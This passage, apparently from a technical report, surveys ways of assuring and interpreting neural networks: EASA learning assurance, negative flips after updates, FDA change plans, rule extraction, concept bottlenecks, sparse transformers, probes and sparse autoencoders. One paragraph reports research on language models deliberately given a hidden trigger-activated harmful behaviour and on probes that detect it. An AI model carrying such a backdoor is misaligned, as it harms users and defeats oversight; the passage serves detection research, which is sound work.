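That number makes the progress look greater than it is. Some of the VGG-16 tasks allowed only a single pixel to change, which leaves most units in a known state. The proofs typically show that small changes to one image don't alter its label, not that the network recognises every pedestrian. That broader claim can't be proved because nobody can write "pedestrian" as a formula over pixels. Formal verification suits a network with a few measured inputs and a numerical limit far better than it suits a language model.

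### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA has tried to combine these measures into a process that a manufacturer could follow. Aircraft software conventionally goes through a V-shaped process, in which developers refine requirements into a design and code, then verify each stage on the way back up. Cima and colleagues describe a W-shaped version for machine learning, which begins and ends with requirements in the same way but has these steps between them:

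1. Developers assemble data for training, validation and testing from the requirements.
2. They choose the candidate architectures and the measures of success.
3. They train and compare the candidates.
4. They evaluate the chosen model on the test data and study its failures.
5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware.
6. They verify the converted model, including its speed and accuracy.
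7. They check independently that the team used the data correctly and that the data satisfy the requirements.

Conversion has its own steps because guarantees from the development computer may not hold on different hardware. Boiten complained that networks have no stages engineers could check between purpose and code. The W-shaped process provides such stages, so an assessor can find a missing weather condition in step 1 or a contaminated test set in step 4. But these are stages in making the network, so they don't describe how it works.

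EASA calls this approach learning assurance. In its 2024 concept paper, it defines the term as planned, systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise, and be robust.

The concept paper also limits where machine learning can be used. Aviation grades the items in a system by how serious their failure would be, with A as the most critical level. EASA will initially accept components trained by supervised learning only if they contain no items at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, where the data have no labels, it will accept only level D. EASA set these limits because there has been little operating experience and there are no accepted ways yet of meeting the hardest objectives. The levels prescribe how carefully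 developers must work, not failure rates, but A and B roughly correspond to the catastrophic and hazardous failures in the table of testing times, which would take years to test even with 1,000 copies.

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. EASA says its detailed specifications respond to the European Union's AI Act. The consultation period is three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). A planned second proposal would connect the general framework to existing aviation rules. EASA told the trade press in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that certified systems could not learn while in operation. Developers would train offline and introduce new versions through a controlled, documented process, while operators monitored performance in service.

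The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems whose processing nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. It wants people to remain the sole decision-makers. The two sides are closer on the near future. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, said in the same article that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for systems that do more than assist a human. Aviation is still starting with advisory systems more than twenty years after Kurd and Kelly's work.

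In June 2026, EASA released a draft that extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate without a person present, and took comments on it until August (EASA, 2026).

### What an update does to old evidence

Suppose a team replaces a network that is right on 90% of cases with one that is right on 92%. Out of 1,000 cases, the results might look like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
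|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 |

The new version corrects 6% of the cases and breaks 4%, which raises accuracy from 90% to 92%. Half of its 80 errors are new. Users who had learned where the old version was unreliable may well be worse off, because they still trust it in the 40 cases that used to work. The accuracy figures alone don't show this, since the same rise could have come with no newly broken cases or with as many as 8%.

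Researchers call these newly broken cases negative flips. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, reduced them in image classifiers by penalising a new network for departing from the old one, especially where the old one was right. Their training loss has roughly the form

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i (\alpha + \beta r_i)\, D_i$$

where $D_i$ is the distance between the two networks' outputs on example $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 if the old network got that example right and 0 if it didn't. The constants $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strong the penalty is. If $\alpha$ is zero, the new network is free to abandon the old one's mistakes. Combining several new networks also reduced flips, at the cost of running all of them.

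Language models have the same problem. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, little better than chance, between its March and June 2023 versions. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, trained a small adapter to keep an updated language model compatible with its predecessor. They reported up to 40% fewer negative flips in the move from Llama 1 to Llama 2, which still leaves most of the flips. All these models are several generations old.

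Counting flips on stored cases is a form of regression testing, which Boiten claimed was impossible. Engineers can also use it to estimate how an update affects cases they didn't store. If none of 3,000 independent random cases gets worse, the 3/n formula gives 95% confidence that the update broke at most 0.1% of all cases. Engineers need correct answers only for the cases where the two versions disagree, since the versions can't differ in correctness where they give the same answer. In the example above, that would be between 100 and 140 of the 1,000 cases.

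Such tests still take a lot of work because, as Boiten points out, retraining is not localised, so the library of cases has to represent everything the network does. If an update newly breaks 0.1% of cases, a library of 500 random cases has only a 39% chance of containing any of them. The library also becomes less informative if engineers keep adding its failures to the training data, because the network may learn those cases without improving on similar ones.

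A long record of safe operation carries over badly for the same reason. Suppose the old version handled 100,000 independent cases without a failure, which gives an upper bound of 0.003%. The new version then agrees with it on 3,000 random cases. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two differ, so its failure rate is at most about

$$0.003\% + 0.1\% = 0.103\%$$

with a combined confidence of at least 90%. Nearly all of this comes from the 3,000 new comparisons. Testing the new version directly on 3,000 cases would have given about the same bound, so the long record has saved the team little except the work of finding the correct answers.

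### Changes approved in advance

Regulators have to decide how much of this evidence a manufacturer must produce again each time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices agree on some changes before they happen. The FDA first issued its final guidance on these predetermined change control plans for AI in December 2024. In the August 2025 version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency recommends that a plan include:

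- the planned modifications;
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device's application. The manufacturer can then make each change the plan covers without a new marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

For example, the maker of a device that detects eye disease in photographs from four types of camera might plan to retrain its network for a fifth. The plan could require 3,000 new test images and a minimum detection rate for each camera type, and allow at most 1% negative flips. Only a version that met every condition could be released to clinics. If the maker later wanted the device to detect a second disease, the plan would not cover that change, and the maker would have to check under the ordinary rules whether it needed a new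 application.

King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* quotes the FDA's draft guidance for devices in general, which calls for "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated."

Under a plan like this, retraining may change any weight in the network, and release depends on the test results. The plan can protect patients only from problems its tests detect. For example, D'Amour and colleagues' two eye-disease models differed clearly in calibration only on images from a new camera, so both could have passed a plan that tested only familiar cameras.

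The FDA's plans cover separate, tested versions. As of late 2024, the agency had authorized no systems that keep learning while in use, according to Healthcare Dive. Adelard considers such systems mostly infeasible to assure, because developers would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe. Kurd and Kelly had already suggested allowing learning during development and stopping it at deployment. Aviation and medicine have thus dealt with instability over time largely by forbidding changes between releases.

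### Detecting a fault and locating it

Behavioural assurance can be enough for a system like the bearing network. It has two numerical inputs, people can measure the true wear, and a mechanic can step in at little cost. Its owners can tolerate one undetected error in 100,000, which a modest network and a decent monitor can plausibly achieve together. For such a job, an unreadable network may even be easier to assure than a rule base of XCON's size that changes every week.

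The case is much weaker for a general-purpose language model. People can ask it anything, so there is no narrow operating domain to test. Many questions have no single correct answer for a monitor to check. Some users also search for inputs that make the model misbehave, and they may look first for a failure that random testing would find once in a million prompts. The 3/n bound doesn't apply to inputs chosen this way.

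Regulators and safety engineers do not rely on behaviour alone either. Kurd and Kelly thought that studying inputs and outputs would not be enough to show that a network computes the right function (G2), and wanted methods that analyse its individual neurons and weights. EASA counts explainability as a key property of any safety-related AI system. It accepts that developers may not always be able to open the black box, and must then reduce the remaining risk by other means. But it lists maintenance staff and accident investigators among the people who need detailed information about a system's inner workings.

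If the bearing network's monitor keeps rejecting estimates, engineers can use the logs to identify which loads and speeds trigger the rejections, and send a mechanic whenever those conditions recur. To correct the network itself, they must either find what produces the bad estimates or retrain it and test everything again.

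## The reply that readable structure can be extracted or built in

To correct a network without retraining it and testing everything again, an engineer needs a description of what it has learned. Cilliers thought that the practical networks of his day could be reduced to a system of rules, and researchers had begun trying to do this in the late 1980s. Some researchers extract a readable model from a trained network, while others restrict the network so that training has to produce readable parts.

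### Growing a decision tree from a network

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented an algorithm called TREPAN, which turns a trained network into a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a classification. TREPAN doesn't use the network's weights. It works only from the network's answers:

1. It runs every training example through the network and labels it with the network's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.
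2. It picks the branch of the tree where another question could do most to improve agreement with the network.
3. It generates extra inputs that would reach this branch and has the network classify them, until it has at least 1,000 cases to work with.
4. It finds the best single question, such as "Is the load above 1.5?", and tries to improve it by adding conditions, as in "Are at least two of these three things true?"
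5. It queries the network again about each new branch, and closes the branch if it can be confident that at least 95% of the inputs there get the same answer.
6. It goes back to step 2 until every branch is closed or the tree has 15 questions.

The priority of a branch in step 2 is

$$\text{reach} \times (1 - \text{fidelity})$$

where reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at the branch, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network.

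Ordinary tree-growing algorithms have little data left by the time they reach the lower branches, whereas TREPAN can generate as much as it needs. But it draws each feature's value separately from the training data, so it may query the network on combinations that never occur, such as a heavy load on a stationary bearing. The "at least two of" questions keep the tree short and directly express the idea that Minsky found was lost when he wrote it out in standard logic.

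Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units. They compared its trees with those of C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA regions that start a gene's activity) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
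| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task. On protein-coding DNA they were also smaller, averaging 10 questions compared with 155.

The promoter task has only two possible answers, so whenever the tree and the network disagreed, exactly one of them was right. They disagreed on 14.3% of cases. Since the network was 3 percentage points more accurate overall, it must have been right and the tree wrong on 8.65% of cases, and the tree right and the network wrong on 5.65%.

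Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argued that extracting rules from a network leads to a dilemma. When the network makes a mistake, the rules can either copy it and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. Zhou argued that the right choice depends on what the rules are for. Someone who wants to use the rules instead of the network should pursue accuracy and ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand the network should do the opposite, because rules that are right where the network is wrong will hide its faults.

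### Four measures of quality

Accuracy and fidelity are two of the four measures that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed for judging extracted rules. Zhou describes how researchers usually define them:

| Measure | Usual definition |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of test cases that the rules classify correctly |
| Fidelity | Share of test cases on which the rules agree with the network |
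| Consistency | Whether rules from different training sessions classify the test cases in the same way |
| Comprehensibility | Number of rules, and number of conditions in each |

Consistency matters most for the problem of unstable units. Rule extraction is consistent if engineers who retrain a network and extract rules again get equivalent rules. The rules don't have to look alike. One network might yield "flag the bearing if at least two of these are true: hot, noisy, overloaded", and another might yield three separate rules that cover the same cases.

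But if two networks give different answers, no extraction method can produce rules that match each network perfectly and also agree with each other. Any two of D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers disagreed on 16% of ordinary images, so perfectly faithful rules extracted from them would disagree on the same images. Using one set of rules for both classifiers would remove the disagreement, but those rules would contradict at least one classifier on each of these images. Their fidelity, averaged over the two classifiers, could not exceed 92%.

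### How 95% fidelity can miss what matters

Suppose a network flags bearings for urgent replacement. Engineers extract a single rule from it, "flag every bearing with a load above 1.5", and compare the rule with the network on 10,000 bearings.

| Bearings | Number | Network flags | Rule flags | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy load | 2,000 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Light load, no crack | 7,900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
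| Light load, cracked | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The rule agrees with the network on 9,500 bearings, so its fidelity is 95%. But it misses every lightly loaded bearing with a crack, which the network recognises from its vibration. If those are the bearings that fail without warning, the rule leaves out the most important thing the network has learned. Measuring fidelity only on the bearings that the network flags barely reveals this omission, because the rule still catches 1,600 of those 1,700, or 94%.

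A larger tree wouldn't necessarily solve this. The network gives the same answer for 7,900 of the 8,000 lightly loaded bearings, or 98.75%, which is enough for TREPAN to close that branch in step 5. Any further questions would concern heavily loaded bearings. Even if the tree classified all of those as the network does, its fidelity would be 99% and it would still miss all 100 cracked bearings in the closed branch. Engineers could require more agreement before TREPAN closes a branch. They could also measure fidelity separately for each type of bearing, but they would have to know which types to check.

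Even a perfect tree wouldn't show which of the network's weights to change. An engineer who finds a bad question in the tree can correct it and use the tree instead of the network, but this doesn't fix the network.

### Extracting states from a recurrent network

A tree that takes one input at a time can't fully describe a recurrent network, whose state also depends on earlier inputs. Researchers, including Giles and colleagues in 1992, have instead extracted finite automata, which have a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. The usual method divides the space of possible activations into regions and treats each region as a state. It then records which region the network moves to after each input, and merges states that always lead to the same outputs.

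The unit whose activation is half its previous activation plus the new input is simple enough to work through. Let the input be 1 for a faulty item on a production line and 0 for a sound one, and let an alarm go off whenever the activation is at least 1.25. If the unit starts at zero, its activation after item $t$ is

$$a_t = x_t + \tfrac{1}{2}x_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{4}x_{t-2} + \dots$$

where everything older than the last three items adds less than 0.25. Activations are always below 2, so dividing the range into eight equal regions separates all eight possible histories of the last three items. After merging, only four states remain.

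| State | What has happened | Alarm | Next state after a sound item | Next state after a faulty item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The last two items were sound | No | A | B |
| B | This item is faulty, and the two before it were sound | No | D | C |
| C | This item is faulty, and so was at least one of the two before it | Yes | D | C |
| D | This item is sound, and the one before it was faulty | No | A | C |

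The table describes the alarm exactly, and an engineer can check whether this is the alarm she wanted. But the result depends on the choice of regions. With only two regions, the states record only whether the last item was faulty. If half of all items are faulty at random, the best two-state automaton gives a different output from the network 12.5% of the time, and using four regions is no better. A poor automaton may therefore result from a bad choice of regions, even when the network has a simple description.

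Larger networks make this harder. Splitting the range of each of 80 units in two gives about $10^{24}$ regions, although a network may visit only a tiny fraction of them. Barez and colleagues think this early work resembles current research on circuits, groups of internal parts that together produce a particular behaviour.

### Starting from rules

Other early methods read rules from a network unit by unit. Thrun (1995), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, noted that this is easier if each unit has few connections and its activation is always close to 0 or 1. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee either condition, so researchers often used special training procedures or architectures.

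One way to get a suitable network is to build it from rules. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, worked with networks whose units correspond to terms in existing expert knowledge. Training then refines the rules, and engineers extract the revised versions.

For example, an expert might say that a bearing needs grease if it is hot and noisy. A unit labelled "needs grease" could have a weight of 4 on each condition and switch on when the weights of the conditions that are met add up to more than 6. Both conditions together give 8, while either alone gives only 4. If training raises the weight on "hot" to 7, heat alone switches the unit on, and an engineer can read the new rule from the weights.

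She can't tell from those weights whether the label is still right. The network may have learned that all hot bearings need grease, or the unit may now pick out bearings that need replacing. Towell and Shavlik wrote that almost every extraction method assumes that training doesn't significantly shift the meaning of units. Engineers would most like to rely on that assumption after extensive retraining, but that is also when it is most doubtful.

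Kurd and Kelly based a safety lifecycle on networks that represent knowledge in symbolic form. Engineers start with written rules and look for hazards in them, much as they would in a conventional design. They then put the rules into a network, refine them through training, extract the refined rules and look for hazards again. Assessors can therefore analyse the design as well as test the network.

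The analysis applies to the network only to the extent that the extracted rules match it. Thrun's method can prove that a given rule agrees with the network, but Craven and Shavlik pointed out that it had no way to search for a concise set of rules. The lifecycle also requires initial rules. Experts can write plausible ones for bearings, but nobody could write a useful set for summarising any document a user might supply.

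### Concepts that the network has to use

Designers who can't write the rules may still know which concepts the rules should mention. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, the first part of the network predicts concepts that people have labelled in the training data. The second part computes the final answer from those predictions alone. A model for identifying birds might predict wing colour and beak shape before it predicts the species. If it gets the wing colour wrong, a user can correct that one value and see how the answer changes.

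The labels also tie each concept to a particular output, so the same output corresponds to wing colour however often engineers retrain the model. Ordinary hidden units lack this stability across training runs.

Unfortunately, the concept outputs can carry information that has nothing to do with their labels, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a model listens to a bearing and has to predict whether it is overheated. The recording also reveals cracks, which aren't on the list of concepts. If engineers train both parts together, the first part may learn to output 0.99 for an overheated bearing with a crack and 0.90 for one without. Both numbers count as a correct "yes". The second part can then calculate

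$$\text{score} = 100 \times (\text{overheated} - 0.95)$$

and recommend scrapping the bearing if the score is positive and cooling it if the score is negative. The cracked bearing scores 4 and the sound one scores −5, so the model makes the right recommendation in both cases.

A mechanic then confirms that the undamaged bearing is overheated and changes the model's value for overheating from 0.90 to 1. The score rises to 5, and the model recommends scrapping a bearing that only needed to cool down. The model had already identified the overheating correctly, and entering the true value made its final answer wrong.

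Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 would stop this leak, but the model could no longer tell cracked bearings from sound ones. Adding "cracked" to the list would solve the problem in this example. Mahinpei and colleagues reported in 2021 that concept outputs encode information beyond the intended concepts, and that the obvious countermeasures don't fully prevent this. In general, designers need labels for everything relevant to the answer, or must accept either leakage or lower accuracy.

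### Setting most of the weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI imposed structure without choosing any rules or concepts. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit could then read from and write to only a few places, which made training less likely to spread a concept over many units.

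To see whether this had worked, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they pruned the model to find the smallest circuit that could still do the task with every other part fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models that predicted code equally well.

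The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One part detects a quotation mark of either kind. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head uses the first part to find the opening mark and copies the second part's value to the end of the text. The four main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. An engineer could use the other 32 as a short list of places to check before changing any of these parts, much like the arrows between the Hubble system's rules.

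A second circuit is a better example of finding a fault. It detects whether a Python list is nested inside another list and therefore needs two closing brackets. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose a flat list has one opening bracket in 10 tokens, an average of 0.1, and a nested list has two, an average of 0.2. A threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1 and the model will treat it as flat. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment can also make the model treat a flat list as nested.

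Gao and colleagues predicted both faults from the circuit and produced them in the full model. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. These results are good evidence that they had understood something real, and an engineer could use the same knowledge to write regression tests that nobody would otherwise have thought of. But interpreting each circuit took roughly a day of a researcher's work, and they had chosen tasks that looked simple. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, which is a much longer list to check.

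### Whether the circuits describe the whole model

Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, but pruning could find circuits for tasks the model doesn't perform. In one test, the "correct" next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got this nonsense task right more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

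Drori also pruned one model 100 times for a task in which it had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. The examples used for pruning always had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by looking at the wrong person and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many of the 77 runs that met the required standard produced circuits that failed almost completely when both people were the same sex. The full model got 81% of those cases right. An engineer who relied on one of these circuits would try to correct a mistake that the full model doesn't make.

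Some nodes changed roles when pruning removed the parts around them. In one circuit, a node that distinguished questions from statements did not do so in the full model. Drori blames the pruning procedure and does not conclude that sparse training is a bad idea. This criticism applies less to Gao and colleagues' successful predictions about brackets, which they tested on the unpruned model.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time without choosing a task, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short description of those places. A description counted only if it still worked on new text. By their strictest test, 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models and 9.6% in one of Drori's had such a description, compared with 1.5% and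 0.4% in two dense models.

Sparse training clearly helped, but most of the remaining weights have no short description that passes the test. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, so an engineer would still have to find out what it contributes.

### Cost, retraining and scale

According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as dense models of comparable ability. Better methods could remove some of this waste, but the researchers don't expect models of this kind ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

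OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* is more optimistic and suggests that larger models could be both capable and interpretable. Larger sparse models improved on smaller ones in both respects, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope to reach the level of ability of GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights.

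Limiting activations may take fewer resources than limiting weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 units in each perceptron layer to be active at a time. They had a language model describe what activated a unit, then use that description to predict whether the unit would be active on other text. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for units in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. The dense model needed only 1,024 units per layer, an eighth as many as the sparse one. When Korznikov and colleagues compressed a sparse layer into a dense one, each dense unit mixed about 150 sparse units.

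None of these experiments shows whether sparse units keep their roles after retraining. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models, but all with the same seed and data order. Sparse weights give some reason for optimism, because mixing the entries of the residual stream, which need not change a dense transformer's behaviour, would generally make many of a sparse transformer's zero weights nonzero. Retraining could still move the quotation-mark detector, or produce a network that handles quotation marks in some other way. Engineers might match the units of two sparse models one by one, but someone would have to test this.

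Researchers have built concept bottlenecks into models closer in size to those in ordinary use. Sun and colleagues built one into a language model with 8 billion weights, but also added an unlabelled layer for information that the listed concepts leave out. That layer needs the same kind of inspection as any other hidden layer.

Gao and colleagues also tried connecting a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the two to exchange activations through simple converters called bridges, then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar change, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues suggest training such sparse models to cover only a narrow but important part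 of a large model's behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

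## Inspecting representations with probes and sparse autoencoders

Most networks in use lack the concept bottlenecks or sparse weights that would make them easier to read, so engineers have to look for readable structure in the activations. The two standard tools for this are probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Before relying on what either tool finds, a maintainer needs to know whether the network uses it and whether repeating the analysis would find it again.

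### Reading a property with a probe

To build a probe, engineers collect activations for inputs whose properties they already know, such as recordings of overheated and normal bearings. They then train a classifier to predict the property from the activations and leave the network itself alone. A linear probe calculates

$$\hat{y} = g(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the vector of activations at one layer, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $g$ turns the score into a prediction. For a yes-or-no property, $g$ can simply check whether the score is positive.

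Suppose the layer has two units and the probe learns $w = (1, 1)$ and $b = -3$. An overheated bearing that produces the activations (3, 1) scores 1, so the probe classifies it as overheated. A normal bearing that produces (1, 1) scores −1, so it is classified as normal. If the probe is right about nearly all new bearings, a later layer could distinguish overheated bearings from normal ones with one weighted sum, but this doesn't show that any later layer does so. The probe may also be detecting something that correlates with heat, such as the bearing's noise.

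The analysis is fairly easy to repeat because the labels fix what the probe is trained to predict. With the usual loss and a small penalty on large weights, a linear probe has only one best solution, so changing the seed should give the same direction. Training on different examples may give a different one, and Barez and colleagues recommend reporting how much results vary across data splits as well as seeds.

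### What the probe could learn by itself

A large probe may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with a control task, in which the researcher replaces the real labels with random ones and trains the same kind of probe again.

For example, to check a probe that tells nouns from verbs, she could toss a coin for every word in the vocabulary and label it A or B wherever it appears. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word has which. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

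$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose a linear probe gets 94% of the real labels right and 62% of the random ones, while a probe with its own hidden layer gets 97% and 93%. The larger probe is more accurate, but its selectivity is 4 points, compared with 32 for the linear probe, so nearly all its accuracy may come from memorization. This probe can't show that the network has the information, though the network may still have it.

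### Testing use by removing and swapping

To find out whether the network uses what a probe has found, researchers can remove it and see what happens. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, they subtract the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

For the overheated bearing, $h \cdot w$ is 4 and $\|w\|^2$ is 2, so subtracting 2 × (1, 1) from (3, 1) gives (1, −1). The probe now gives every bearing the same score, so it can't tell them apart.

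If the next layer reads only unit 1, its input falls from 3 to 1, so the network was using something along that direction. If the next layer instead subtracts unit 2 from unit 1, it gets 2 both before and after, so this layer ignores the information even though the probe was correct.

Neither result is conclusive. The output may stay the same because the network has a second copy of the information elsewhere, and it may change because the subtraction removed something besides heat. In activation patching, a useful complement, researchers take the overheated bearing's part along $w$, which is (2, 2), and substitute it for the normal bearing's part along $w$. If the network then treats the normal bearing as overheated, that part of the activations is enough to cause the behaviour.

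A detector can be useful for monitoring if the information is present in the network's representations, even if the network doesn't use the particular direction the detector reads. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on language models that researchers had deliberately given a hidden harmful behaviour, which a trigger in the prompt switched on. Simple linear detectors ranked triggered inputs above normal ones more than 99% of the time. Such a detector can serve as an alarm, but an engineer would need to know more to repair the behaviour.

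### How a sparse autoencoder works

Probes find only properties that someone has thought of and labelled. SAEs need no labels, and because of superposition, engineers give them many more directions than the layer has units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the standard design, which processes an activation vector $x$ as follows:

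1. The encoder calculates a weighted sum of the activations for every entry in the dictionary.
2. A ReLU turns negative sums into zeros. The result is the code $f$, in which most numbers should be zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its number in the code and adds up the results to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the code.

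In symbols,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where a larger $\lambda$ makes the code sparser.

Here is an invented dictionary of four entries for a layer with two units. The input is a French contract, which produces the activation vector (3, −2). For simplicity, the encoder's weights are the same as the directions, and both $b$ terms are zero.

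| Entry | Direction | Weighted sum | Code | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | (3, 0) |
| Poetry | (0, 1) | −2 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Computer code | (−1, 0) | −3 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Legal text | (0, −1) | 2 | 2 | (0, −2) |

The contributions add up to (3, −2), so the error is zero. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5. Training can still reduce the loss by lowering both active numbers by 0.05, which adds 0.005 of error but cuts the penalty by 0.01. The penalty therefore makes SAEs slightly understate the strength of active features.

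TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest numbers in the code. With $k = 2$, the contract's code stays at 3 and 2. With $k = 1$, only "French" would remain.

The entries of a real SAE start out unnamed. Researchers then name each one, or have a language model name it, based on the text that activates it.

### Two dictionaries for one plane

A second SAE with a different seed might learn the same four directions rotated by 45 degrees. Two of them would be active for the French contract:

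$$3.54 \times (0.71, -0.71) + 0.71 \times (0.71, 0.71) = (3, -2)$$

Someone naming these entries might call the first "French legal text" and the second "French poetry". The reconstruction is again exact apart from rounding, with two active entries. Both dictionaries therefore give a TopK SAE with $k = 2$ the same loss, and which one it learns depends on chance.

A penalty on the sum of the code does distinguish the two dictionaries. For the contract, the numbers add up to 5 in the first dictionary and 4.24 in the second, while for plain French text at (3, 0), they add up to 3 and 4.24. Over a large collection of texts, one dictionary will usually have the lower total, so different runs are more likely to agree on it.

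In most studies, two features count as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions, which is the dot product after scaling both to length 1, is at least 0.7. In this plane, each rotated direction has a similarity of 0.71 to the nearest original ones, so it just passes. In three dimensions, rotated directions can fail this test. For example, the directions (2, 2, 1), (−2, 1, 2) and (1, −2, 2), each divided by 3, are at right angles to one another and span the same space as the three axes. But none has a similarity above 0.67 to any axis, so all three features would count as lost.

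### How often features recur

In an early check, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its SAE training runs were robust to a change of random seed, but it compared only two seeds.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, got a very different result with larger TopK dictionaries. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this test, the SAEs shared only 42% of their features for the small language model Pythia-160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B.

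Many of the unshared features had clear meanings. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of features still appeared in only one of them. So if an engineer searches a single SAE for a feature related to legal citations and finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the network lacks one.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on activations from one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one reference SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them, but 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. In further results for the same layer and dictionary size, these two groups made up 45% and 8% of features.

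### Why the figures disagree

Barez and colleagues write that often fewer than half of all features survive a change of seed. They don't give a model, dictionary size or matching rule for this figure, but in the same passage they cite Paulo and Belrose, whose figures of 42% and 30% are consistent with it.

The number to compare with these is 75%, since it is also the average share of features that match in one other run. The 45% or 52% of features that recur in nearly every run is a different measure, and is close to half only by coincidence.

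Several differences could explain the gap between 75% and 42%:

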